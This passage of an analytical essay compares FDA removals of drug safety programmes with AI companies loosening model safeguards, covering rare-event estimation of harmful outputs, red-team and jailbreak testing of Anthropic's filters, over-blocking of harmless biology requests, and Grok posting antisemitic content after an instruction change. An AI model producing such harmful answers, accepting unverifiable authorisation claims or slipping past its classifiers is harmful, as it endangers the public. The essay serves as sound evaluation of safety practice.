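| Harmful cases found | Upper limit per week with 60,000 cases | Cases needed for a limit of 10 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 60,000 |
| 1 | 16 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 21 | 126,000 |
| 3 | 26 | 155,000 |

The company must choose the sample size in advance. If it keeps adding cases until the result passes, the real chance of error will be higher than 5%.

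Reviewers also miss some harmful cases. If they miss a fifth of them, a clean sample of 60,000 puts a limit of 10 a week only on the cases they would catch. The limit on all harmful cases is 10/0.8, or 12.5 a week. To lower it to 10, the company needs 75,000 clean cases. It can estimate the miss rate by adding known harmful requests to the sample, but that estimate is also uncertain. If reviewers catch 160 of 200 planted requests, their true catch rate could be as low as 74%, and the company would then need about 81,000 clean cases.

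A filter can fail this test even when it is blocking very few harmful requests. If it blocks 5 a week, half the limit, a perfect review of 60,000 cases has only a 22% chance of finding none. At 1 a week, the chance is 74%. A company that expects a true rate close to its limit should plan a much larger review or reconsider the limit.

Suppose the planted cases confirm that reviewers catch at least 80%, and the company then reviews 75,000 requests and finds nothing harmful. At a minute each, the reviews take 1,250 hours, which a large company can easily manage. The company has met its standard and can reasonably proceed to a limited rollout. It should not yet lift the refusal for everyone, because the sample came from people who were asking a chatbot that usually refused. If harmful requests triple once people learn that the chatbot now answers, the limit of 10 becomes 30. But many of the people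 making those requests could read the dose on the packet, so there may be far fewer injuries than requests.

### Measuring injuries directly

To measure injuries, the company would have to compare users who have the safeguard with users who don't. Suppose 1 in 10,000 users suffers a serious medicine overdose in a given period with the safeguard on, and the company would accept an increase of half, to 1.5 in 10,000. It allows a one-sided error of 2.5% and wants an 80% chance of passing if the change is harmless. The number of users needed in each group is about

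2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where p is the rate, 0.0001, and d is the margin, 0.00005. The answer is about 630,000 users per group. Each group would have around 63 overdoses, so the whole decision would rest on roughly 126 people.

Doubling the margin cuts the requirement to a quarter, about 157,000 users per group. If the injury is ten times rarer and the margin is still half the rate, the company needs ten times the original number of users. A popular chatbot may have that many, but its developer seldom learns which users were hospitalized. If it hears of only one overdose in ten, the rate it can observe falls to 1 in 100,000, and it needs about 6.3 million users per group. The inhaler trials avoided this problem because doctors followed each patient for six months.

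### Rare answers from a model

When the safeguard is a trained refusal, part of the uncertainty comes from the model itself, which may refuse a question many times and then answer it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small open models without trying to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when they sampled one answer to each, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers to each. A developer that tests each question only once could easily mistake an unreliable refusal for a reliable one.

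Drawing 10,000 samples for every question takes a lot of compute, so they used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely it was in the original. If the unsafe version produces an answer 100 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one hundredth. With 500 samples they could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000, whereas finding no harmful answers in 500 samples from the original would only rule out rates above 0.6%. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative that needs no unsafe version. This method samples from the original model and keeps shifting effort towards partial answers that look likely to become harmful.

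These methods let a developer check with far fewer resources whether further training has weakened a refusal. But they depend on an automated judge to decide which answers are harmful, and they don't estimate how many people will ask the questions. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording of a question could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so the developer has to test many versions of each question.

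### What counting cannot settle

Counting fails for disasters that are very rare and very large. The rule of three also works for time: if no disaster happens in T years, the upper limit is about 3/T a year. Three years without a biological attack are therefore compatible with an average of one attack a year. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Those are guesses, but a fivefold increase would be terrible and almost impossible to detect, because even at 1.5% a year the average wait for the first such epidemic is 67 years.

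The developer has to break the risk into parts and test the parts it can. Let A be the number of serious attempts a year, b the chance that an attempt gets past the protections that remain, u the amount by which the model's help raises the chance of success, and D the damage from a success. The expected harm each year is roughly

A × b × u × D

and relaxing a safeguard raises it by raising b. Nobody can measure A or D well. If tests show that either b or u is close to zero, however, the other factors matter much less.

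Capability tests help estimate the harm a model could do without the safeguard. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with limited training in biology performed at or above expert level on computer-based tasks when they had help from language models. That is a reason to keep strong safeguards on such help, although success at a computer does not guarantee success in a laboratory. Evidence that people can do no more with a model than with a textbook would support relaxing the safeguards, but only if the testers had tried hard to get useful help from the model, because testers who made little effort would get the same result.

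Testers estimate b by switching off the safeguard that the developer wants to relax and attacking the remaining protections. If 300 attacks all fail, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 1% on the success rate per attempt, provided that real attackers are no better than the testers. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, still has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

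## How drugs are watched after a safeguard is removed

An estimate of the harm from dropping a safeguard can be wrong, so someone has to watch for harm afterwards. When the FDA ends a drug's safety programme (REMS), the drug stays under the routine monitoring that covers other medicines. This monitoring is fairly good at detecting a new kind of harm but much worse at detecting a modest rise in a known one, which is the change to expect if the programme had been preventing some of that harm.

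### What stays in force

The boxed warning and the patient leaflet stay and may keep some doctors and patients careful, but they don't show how many people are harmed. To find that out, the FDA depends on adverse event reports, insurance claims, health records, and sometimes studies it has ordered the manufacturer to do.

Doctors, pharmacists and patients can report a suspected side effect through the FDA's MedWatch programme. Manufacturers are also legally required to report, and the FDA confirmed that this requirement would continue for the six CAR T cancer therapies. A report can reach the agency within days of an injury, so this is the quickest source. But someone has to suspect the drug and report it, and reports often contain too little detail to use. When the FDA looked at reports of deaths among clozapine patients from 2015 to 2023, nearly half of the American ones recorded no adverse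 event except death. If a patient died of an infection after missing several blood tests, the report might contain nothing to connect the two.

The FDA's Sentinel system captures injuries whether or not anyone suspects a drug caused them. Analysts can count patients as well as injuries, so they can calculate a rate. It is slower, though. A clozapine query sent to 13 data partners in March 2024 could only use data up to September 2023. Most blood results are also missing. When the FDA limited its clozapine analysis to patients with linked results, it lost over 90% of them, including everyone on Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes that cover most of the clozapine patients in the database. Sentinel can therefore show a fall in testing, but it is poorly suited to counting any resulting cases of neutropenia.

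Studies ordered by the FDA are the slowest source of evidence, but they can answer questions the other sources can't. Manufacturers of CAR T therapies must follow patients for 15 years after treatment, mainly to find out whether the therapy causes new cancers. This requirement stayed in place when the REMS ended in June 2025 because the FDA had imposed it separately.

Even 15 years of follow-up may leave much uncertainty. Suppose a study enrols 1,000 patients but follows them for only five years on average, because many die of their original cancer or lose touch. That gives 5,000 patient-years. If nobody develops a new cancer of the kind in question, the rule of three puts the upper limit at 3/5,000, or 6 cases a year per 10,000 patients. If some patients do develop one, the cause may be unclear, since most of them have also had chemotherapy, which can cause cancer.

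### When the programme was the measuring instrument

A REMS often produces much of the evidence about the risk it controls. Under the last version of the clozapine programme, prescribers submitted a monthly form with each patient's blood counts. The manufacturers received more than 2.8 million of these forms in about two and a half years, and the forms were the FDA's only national record of the counts. All of the programme's operations ceased on June 13, 2025 (Psychiatric Times, 2025), so the FDA lost this record on the same day it removed the check.

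The programme's record was poor, so losing it matters less than it might seem. Besides containing mistyped counts and missing outcomes, the programme had added many errors to the FDA's database of adverse events. The FDA judged 2,512 reports of neutropenia to be probably false because the recorded count was below 10 and nobody had described a complication or changed the treatment in response. By August 2024 the manufacturers had corrected or withdrawn 380 erroneous reports and said they could not confirm another 5,766.

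The start of the merged programme in October 2015 suggests how strongly a REMS can affect reporting. Borrelli, Lee and Caffrey (2020), in *Clozapine and hematologic adverse reactions*, found 42 reports of blood disorders with clozapine in the year before and 576 in the year after, while total clozapine reports hardly changed. Compared with other drugs, the reporting rate rose twelvefold. The year before had unusually few such reports, but the new rate was still more than five times that of the previous decade. Some of the increase may have been real, because the new rules let patients stay on clozapine at lower neutrophil counts. But doctors also had new instructions to report, and the publicity may have made them more alert. Reports could now fall for the opposite reasons.

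The only remaining data are the few reports that come from outside the programme. From January 2017 to September 2024, the FDA found only 79 such cases of neutropenia, of which 34 were severe and 3 fatal. At that rate of about ten cases a year, chance alone will usually put the yearly count anywhere from 4 to 17. If neutropenia became 50% more common, the average would rise to 15, but a given year's count would have only a one-in-four chance of exceeding 17. The count could also rise without any increase in harm, because doctors who used to report cases to the programme may now report them to the FDA instead.

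Data from an earlier change in enforcement are just as hard to interpret. The FDA stopped enforcing some clozapine requirements in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. *Impact of FDA's Enforcement Discretion of Clozapine REMS Program* found no significant change in the trend of neutropenia reports afterwards. Reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart that clozapine can also cause, did decline, and so did the share of reports that involved a death. It would be surprising if weaker blood-test rules protected the heart. Doctors may have blamed COVID-19 for cases they would once have blamed on clozapine.

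The FDA dropped part of its monitoring of CAR T therapies a year before it lifted the restrictions on them. In June 2024 it ended the requirement to report suspected cytokine release syndrome and neurological reactions specifically under the REMS, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA removes CAR-T access barriers*. The rules on certification and tocilizumab stayed for another year, as AJMC's *FDA Expands Access to Approved CAR T-Cell Therapies by Eliminating REMS* (2025) explains. So when the agency said in June 2025 that reports had "remained stable", the most recent year of reports had been collected under looser rules. Reports from the next few years will be even harder to interpret. Fierce Pharma quotes an expert's prediction that the lighter monitoring and driving rules would double the use of these therapies. If that happens, reports should double even if the treatment is as safe as before,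 and a smaller increase could mean either that the treatment has become safer or that fewer of the reactions are being reported.

### No public threshold for going back

The FDA set no public threshold for restoring either of the programmes it removed in June 2025. In its notice on clozapine, the agency asks patients and professionals to report side effects, and in its notice on CAR T, it promises to tell the public about new information. Neither notice gives a death rate, a testing rate or a number of reports that would prompt a review. The agency may have internal limits, but doctors and patients have no published figure for judging whether a removal was a mistake.

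The FDA could reinstate the clozapine programme if new safety information emerged, but doing so would be laborious. The programme had more than 35,000 active prescribers, 27,000 pharmacies and 149,000 patients, who would have to be enrolled again in a new computer system. The last two changes of system interrupted patients' treatment, so the FDA will probably want strong evidence before making a third. The remaining sources of safety information are unlikely to provide that evidence quickly.

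The FDA could have announced that it would reopen the question if the share of new clozapine courses with a blood test in the 30 days before the first dose fell below a threshold such as 50%. Its analysis of Sentinel data put that share at 69% in 2010–2015, 65% in 2015–2019 and 63% in 2020–2023. Claims data miss some tests but would still show a steep fall, and testing would decline before deaths rose. For both drugs and AI systems, such a threshold should be chosen before the safeguard is removed, when nobody yet knows which side it will favour.

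### Clozapine since June 2025

The largest study so far is about prescribing. *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026) used health records from 62 American organisations to follow about 201,000 adults with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder from January 2024 to spring 2026. It looked for a change from March 2025, just after the FDA announced the end of the programme. The rate of new prescriptions rose steadily from then on, without an initial jump. It averaged 9.9 per 10,000 patients a month before March 2025 and 15.0 afterwards, and reached 26.5 in April 2026.

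Although the rate rose, the number of new prescriptions fell from an average of 154 a month to 140. The rate rose because the number of patients in the calculation dropped by about a third, from 157,000 to 103,000. Had it stayed at 157,000, 140 prescriptions would have meant a rate of 8.9 per 10,000 patients, slightly lower than before. The higher rate may be real if whole hospitals left the database, but it may be an artefact if records of patients who rarely see a doctor went missing or arrived late. Preusch and colleagues warn readers to consider the rates alongside the raw numbers. They also had no comparison group, and their data leave out state psychiatric hospitals, where many patients start clozapine.

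Other evidence suggests that the paperwork was only part of the problem. Preusch and colleagues cite a survey in which about a fifth of 155 psychiatric nurses with advanced training said they were likely to prescribe clozapine now that the programme had gone. *Clozapine Remains Underused After REMS Elimination* (Rubio, 2026), an October interview, discusses why so few patients get the drug more than a year after the programme ended. One reason is that payment rates don't account for the extra care it requires. So far, the improvement in access that the FDA expected is about as uncertain as the harm from removing the programme.

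There is one study of blood testing, and it is very small. In *Impact of clozapine risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) removal*, Moton, Ledan and colleagues (2026) examined 63 patients at Kaiser Permanente, a large health care organisation, in the six months before and after the programme ended. Every patient had all the required tests in both periods, and one developed mild neutropenia. The result is encouraging for Kaiser, whose clinics and pharmacies belong to one organisation and evidently kept up their routines. It is weak evidence about patients who see a psychiatrist in one place and collect tablets in another. The study is also too small to settle whether ending the programme caused harm. The second period had 58 patients and no severe neutropenia, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5% for the rate of severe cases, more than ten times the VA's figure for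 a full year.

Testing may also decline because doctors are following published advice. In May 2025 an Oregon advisory group on mental health care, MHCAG (2025), recommended weekly tests for 18 weeks, monthly tests for the rest of the first year, quarterly tests in the second year and annual tests after that. A doctor who follows this schedule orders roughly 26 tests in the first year, compared with 39 under the FDA label, and one in the third year instead of 12.

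There is decent evidence for testing long-term patients less often. *Clozapine-Associated Neutropenia among People on Clozapine in Japan* used national blood-test data and found only two cases of agranulocytosis, an almost complete loss of neutrophils, in 11,361 patient-years after the second year of treatment. By the third year the rate was about a seventieth of the first-year rate. An overall fall in American testing would therefore mean little. Anyone who monitors the change should count tests in the first 18 weeks of treatment separately, because it is important that doctors keep doing those.

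No published study gives a national rate of testing or severe neutropenia since the removal. *Risk of neutropenia-related hospitalisation among clozapine initiators* (Sarpatwari, Mahesri and colleagues, 2026), the Brigham comparison with olanzapine, appeared in 2026, but its data end in 2022. National rates are missing partly because patients who started clozapine in the second half of 2025 did not all complete six months of treatment until mid-2026. With a delay like that of the 2024 Sentinel query, their claims would become available only around the end of 2026. The VA is the most promising source because its unusually complete blood records never depended on the REMS, but in November 2024 its staff were still reviewing patients' charts for the earlier period.

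### Alosetron: withdrawn, restored and slowly released

The FDA has not yet reinstated any of the restrictions it removed from clozapine or CAR T therapies. The best-documented case of the agency both tightening and relaxing controls on a drug is alosetron (Lotronex), a treatment for women with irritable bowel syndrome whose main symptom is diarrhoea. The FDA approved it in February 2000. In August the agency told the manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome, to provide a leaflet warning patients of the risks, according to *Alosetron tablets removed from market* (2001). That month the consumer group Public Citizen petitioned for a ban, citing 26 cases of ischemic colitis, in which part of the bowel loses its blood supply.

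On November 28, soon after the leaflet was introduced, Glaxo Wellcome announced that it was withdrawing the drug. The FDA had requested the withdrawal, according to *Irritable Bowel Syndrome (IBS) Drug Alosetron (LOTRONEX) Withdrawn From the Market* (2001) in Public Citizen's newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills. FDA's *Lotronex (alosetron hydrochloride) Information* lists at least 49 cases of ischemic colitis and 21 of serious complications from constipation by then. Some patients had died or needed surgery.

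Adverse event reports worked well here because ischemic colitis is dramatic, and a doctor who sees it soon after a patient starts a new bowel drug has good reason to suspect the drug. But the early count was too low. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills, the FDA had 84 reports of ischemic colitis by April 2002, 17 months after the drug came off the market. Many of the extra cases were presumably late reports. If a regulator waits for a fixed number of reports before acting, more patients will usually have been injured than it knows about.

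Withdrawing alosetron also hurt the women it had helped. Patient groups, some of which received money from drug companies, campaigned for its return. The drug returned in June 2002 for severe, long-lasting cases that had not responded to other treatment, and doctors had to attest that they were qualified to prescribe it. Patients had gone 19 months without the drug because no restricted programme existed when the danger became clear.

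Easing the restrictions took far longer. In 2010 the FDA approved a formal REMS that required prescribers to train and enrol, patients to sign a form, and pharmacies to accept only paper prescriptions with a special sticker. In 2016, 14 years after the drug's return, the agency made the training voluntary and dropped the sticker. It then monitored the drug for about seven years before ending the programme (Healio, November 2023).

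The two steps gave the FDA a long period of use under weaker restrictions, with the rest of the programme still in place. It had no such period for most other drugs. Fewer and fewer doctors took the voluntary training, but surveys showed that prescribers still understood the risks. The FDA also noted that reports of the two complications had been stable since 2002, but the number of patients had been falling, so the rate may have risen. The Sentinel analysis is better evidence. It found that among women who started alosetron between 2016 and 2020, the rate of ischemic colitis matched the rate on the label.

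The FDA also argued that if it had misjudged alosetron's risk, relatively few people would be exposed before it found out. Patients now had other treatments, so it did not expect more of them to take the drug once the programme ended. This argument did not apply to clozapine or CAR T, because the FDA removed those programmes partly so that more patients would get the treatment.

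## How AI companies have loosened safeguards so far

The FDA eased alosetron's restrictions in two steps about seven years apart and monitored the drug in between. An AI company can change a filter or an instruction within hours, and it usually decides for itself how much to explain. We can compare the known cases by what the company loosened, why it did so, what evidence it published, who outside the company checked that evidence, and what the company monitored afterwards.

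### Fable 5's biology filter

Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions when Anthropic launched it in June 2026. Anthropic's earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions connected with biological weapons. The company said it no longer trusted that approach because well-resourced groups might seek the model's help with dangerous research and because its models had become better at practical scientific work. In the launch system card, Anthropic judged that the model could significantly help such groups if it had no safeguards. The company later cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

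Two outside firms measured how much the first filter blocked. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the testing firm Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Another firm, Artificial Analysis, found that the model handed over about 8% of the tasks in a general index of ten tests, mostly science questions. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reported user complaints that harmless requests stopped their sessions mid-task.

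In August Anthropic loosened the filter by revising its "constitution", the written rules for permitted and blocked content that the classifier learns from. (This is separate from Claude's constitution, which describes how the model should behave.) Over several weeks, Anthropic added detailed descriptions of harmless uses and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then wrote new training data based on the revised rules, retrained the classifier and tested it. Fable 5 now answers many more everyday questions about health and biology. Requests about virology, toxicology or molecular design still go to a less capable model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

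Anthropic has described the size of the change in two ways. In August it said that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its testing. In September it said that the filter fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. These are different quantities. Suppose the old filter caused 1,000 fallbacks, 800 on elementary questions and 200 on professional work. An 85% drop in all fallbacks would leave 150. An 85% drop in the elementary ones alone would leave 320, a total drop of 68%. The difference matters to biologists because, in the second case, their professional work would trigger as many fallbacks as before.

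Neither figure measures how many harmful requests the new filter misses, and Anthropic did not publish that number. If the old filter blocked 100,000 requests a week, 100 of them harmful, and the new one blocks 15,000, fallbacks have dropped by 85% whether the new filter still catches 99 of the harmful requests or only 60. Anthropic says the filter still "generally" blocks harmful content and dual-use research (work that could serve good or harmful ends), but "generally" could mean 90% of the time or 99.9%.

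Anthropic has published much more about how the model could be misused. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that biology experts had given the model a median score of 2 out of 4 for how much it would help an attacker, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any of the company's models the top score, which would mean that it provides the rare insights of a world-leading specialist. In a harmless exercise, teams of biologists and AI experts planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and seven of the nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. These results are a good reason to keep professional biology behind a filter, but they don't measure how well the filter works.

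The fallback model for blocked biology requests also changed, from Opus 4.8 in June to Opus 5 by August. On a virology test that includes images, Opus 5 scored 0.55, while Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model, scored 0.59. Human experts averaged 0.22. Falling back to Opus 5 therefore withholds fairly little on questions like those in the test. Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable in biology overall, and one virology test isn't enough to confirm or refute that. But a company can loosen a safeguard by upgrading the fallback model, even if it doesn't change the filter.

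Anthropic did not name any outside group that had tested the new filter. The experts it consulted commented on the rules, which is useful but doesn't show how the trained classifier behaves. Vals AI and Artificial Analysis could provide some of this outside testing by repeating their measurements.

The company did not announce specific monitoring for the August change either. Its 30-day data retention still applied, and it asked users for feedback. This feedback will be lopsided, because a student whose question about cells is blocked may complain, while someone who gets a dangerous answer has good reason not to report it.

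### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

In the cybersecurity case, Anthropic first tightened safeguards by suspending Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. It then ended the suspension in stages, which was a large relaxation. A set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on June 26, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on July 1.

Anthropic gave several pieces of evidence that the return was safe. Fable 5 had written a demonstration attack for only one software flaw, and every weaker model Anthropic tested on that flaw, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This supports the company's view that the incident had revealed no unusual ability. The company also said that when the new classifier fails to block the reported technique, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

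Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, highlighted the classifier's success rate of over 99%, but that figure applies only to a single known technique. A classifier trained to stop a particular attack should do well against that attack, so the figure is little evidence of how the classifier would do against a new one.

The outside check was stronger here than for biology. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reported that they agreed both were "extraordinarily strong", but gave no scores. This verdict doesn't help much in judging the change, because it doesn't show why the model needed a new classifier before it could return if the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong. The UK's AI Security Institute had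 been a little less reassuring at launch, having made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test without completing one.

Anthropic invited security researchers to report new ways around the filter and began setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. These monitoring measures are better suited to finding weaknesses in the filter than to measuring harm.

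### The safety margin

In a post published after Fable 5's return, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four classes, which help to locate its safety margin of deliberately blocked, probably harmless requests:

| Class | Examples | Treatment on Fable 5 in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Blocked |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Blocked until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
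| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Often allowed, but a large fraction blocked |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allowed, apart from false positives |

Most of the margin lies in the third class and some in the fourth. If the filter also blocks requests that are well short of plainly harmful, it will still catch a harmful request that it rates as somewhat safer than it is. The margin also protects against jailbreaks, because someone who gets slightly past the filter reaches only material that was probably harmless.

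This second function makes the margin risky to narrow. A narrower margin blocks ordinary users less often, but it may also let the same jailbreak reach more dangerous material. A company that narrows its margin should therefore test the new filter against deliberate attacks as well as ordinary requests. Anthropic illustrated its August biology change as a boundary moving towards the harmful end, partly because the classifier had become better at telling requests apart. It stressed that its classifiers must withstand jailbreaks, but published no jailbreak test results for the new biology filter.

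Anthropic has explained the margin with diagrams rather than numbers. A useful number would be how many harmless requests the filter blocks for each additional harmful one it catches. Without a figure like this, users can see that the margin is inconvenient but can't tell how much protection it adds.

The July post also proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. After the initial calculation, Anthropic may raise the rating but not lower it. The scale gives the company a public basis for tightening a safeguard quickly, but it is not meant for deciding when to loosen one.

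One part of the scale is still relevant to loosening safeguards, because Anthropic measures what a jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have. Its example is Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. Getting a model to find the flaw before anyone knew about it would have been serious, but doing so today would score zero because every scanner detects it. By this logic, a safeguard no longer serves its purpose once other tools can do what it blocks.

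That is reasonable for one company at one moment. But if every developer reasons this way, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them. Each company could truthfully say that its own change added almost no risk, even though together the changes had made attacks much easier.

### Allowing Fable 5.1 to find software flaws

In September Anthropic narrowed its cybersecurity restrictions when it released Fable 5.1, aiming to help defenders more than attackers. Any user may now ask the model to find flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. The restrictions still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form computers run, because attackers often have only the compiled version. They also block exploit writing and penetration testing.

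Anthropic's own tests give good support for allowing Fable 5.1 to find flaws but not exploit them. In a test on open-source software, Mythos 5.1 (the same model with more permissive safeguards) found at least a crash in 78.7% of trials, and Opus 5 did in 79.4%. Opus 5 was already available to everyone and allowed to look for flaws in source code, so giving Fable 5.1 the same permission probably added little danger. The two models differed much more in writing exploits. Mythos 5.1 reached the top score on 17 targets in the open-source test, compared with 4 for Opus 5. In a separate test on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 98% of attempts, compared with 52% for Opus 5.

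The distinction between source code and compiled programs is less convincing. Much important software is open source, so attackers can read its source code too. The distinction probably favours defenders on average, but a filter can't distinguish defenders from attackers by looking at public code.

This time, Anthropic reported both kinds of error. The classifier caught all or nearly all of a set of harmful examples. To measure how often it blocked harmless requests, the company sampled cybersecurity traffic from Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5. Using traffic from other models was sensible, because people who expect Fable to refuse may have stopped asking it such questions.

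Once a filter gets a perfect or nearly perfect score on harmful examples, the test is too easy to show whether a later version has become slightly worse. Harmful requests to find flaws in compiled programs were a more discriminating test. Fable 5.1's filter did well on them, while Claude Sonnet 5's missed some. The language model that sorted the traffic could also share some of the classifier's blind spots, so human reviewers should check a sample of its decisions.

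Three outside groups also tested the changed safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking them and found no universal jailbreak. It could not get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it did get one with the help of a weaker model. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts without getting anything an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan asked for information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use subjects and got useful answers on two of the dual-use ones. Anthropic hired the first two firms and published all three results itself, so the testers were not fully independent. Still, Anthropic reported no outside testing at all for the August biology filter.

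The 60% drop in false positives is again ambiguous, because Anthropic's launch announcement also describes it as around 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. The second figure includes blocks that were correct under the old policy.

Anthropic also changed several things at once. If attacks using Fable increased that autumn, it would be hard to tell whether the looser filter or the more capable model released with it had caused the increase. Some of the relevant conversations would be gone because of the temporary exception from data retention for eligible business customers. Under the planned replacement, customers would store the data on their own cloud infrastructure and, by default, do any human review themselves.

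### ChatGPT and mental health

OpenAI announced a relaxation of ChatGPT's restrictions before it published the evidence. On October 14, 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to be careful about mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. He wrote that OpenAI could now safely relax the restrictions in most cases because it had reduced the serious problems and had new tools. He promised a version with a more human-like personality within weeks, and erotica for verified adults in December.

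OpenAI published the data on October 27 in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. The company estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

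OpenAI also reported that in difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91% of its updated model's answers met the company's standard, up from 77% for the previous version. On psychosis and mania, the share rose from 27% to 92%. Clinicians recruited by OpenAI rated more than 1,800 answers and found fewer bad ones from the updated model than from an older one, though they agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

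These are real improvements in how the model responds to someone in crisis, but they don't show whether the more human-like personality Altman announced would make vulnerable people more attached to the chatbot. The best evidence about that would come from comparing users with and without the change. The prevalence figures also came without earlier ones, so readers could not tell whether the problem was shrinking.

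Steven Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI, argued in *The New York Times* that the public deserved proof rather than the company's word. He called for regular public reports on mental health. OpenAI did promise to add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard tests for future models. These tests can show whether a model has become worse, but they don't measure what happens to its users.

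OpenAI missed the December date it had announced for adult content and postponed the feature to early 2026 while it worked on estimating users' ages. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. An age check that mistakes a child for an adult exposes the child to the content, which is a more serious error than annoying an adult by treating them as a child.

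### Loosening by accident

Elon Musk's company xAI unintentionally loosened some of the restraints on Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, according to the company. Late on July 7, 2025, a software update added outdated instructions to the ones Grok was following. The added instructions were to match the tone of the posts it answered and not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. xAI disabled Grok's function on X on the afternoon of July 8, about 16 hours after the update.

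xAI apologised on July 12 and said its engineers had found the lines responsible by removing and testing individual instructions. They then deleted the outdated code, and xAI promised to publish the new instructions. The explanation is fairly specific, but it came from xAI alone. It also leaves out that xAI had deliberately told Grok the same week not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. xAI removed that line too, on July 8.

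A company can reverse an instruction much faster than it can retrain a model, and xAI reversed its instruction within a day. But xAI ran its experiments after the harm had occurred, and running the same tests before the update would probably have revealed the problem.

Training a new model can also weaken a safeguard unintentionally. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful requests in seven languages, with the separate classifiers turned off. When developers used it without added instructions, it responded harmlessly 94.7% of the time, down from 96.9% for Fable 5. Anthropic grades these tests strictly, and many of the failed responses discouraged drug use but gave too much practical detail. On Anthropic's own chat website, where the company adds safety instructions, both models responded harmlessly about 99.5% of the time. The decline therefore mattered mainly for products that other developers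 had built without similar instructions.

### Looser limits for vetted users

Anthropic has also relaxed safeguards for selected users rather than for everyone. A security tester and a criminal may send identical requests, and the tester differs only in having permission to test the system. The model is poor at judging who has permission. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. It is therefore safer for the company to check users' identity and work before relaxing safeguards for them.

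Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives security teams reduced cybersecurity safeguards, and its Life Sciences Verification Program gives researchers looser biology limits. Both are meant to lift only the restrictions that get in the way of the user's work. At the June launch, Anthropic expected to admit some researchers to the biology programme within weeks, but it said in a later announcement about support for scientists that researchers in biology and chemistry were still limited to its Opus models for the time being. By September it had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described both programmes as recently expanded and open to applications.

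Vetting determines who may use a capability, but it doesn't estimate how much harm those people will do. Its main advantage is that the company can watch a small, known group more easily and can withdraw one organisation's access without restricting everybody else. An approved laboratory can still have a dishonest employee or lose control of an account.

The monitoring has a gap where it may matter most. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, users of Mythos models must by default let the company keep their data for 30 days. But eligible customers in the cybersecurity programme with an existing zero-data-retention agreement can keep that agreement until the new storage system is available. Some of the people with the strongest cybersecurity capabilities may therefore leave the shortest record. The exception is understandable because security firms handle secrets about their clients'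 weaknesses, but it makes Anthropic rely more heavily on having chosen the right customers.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

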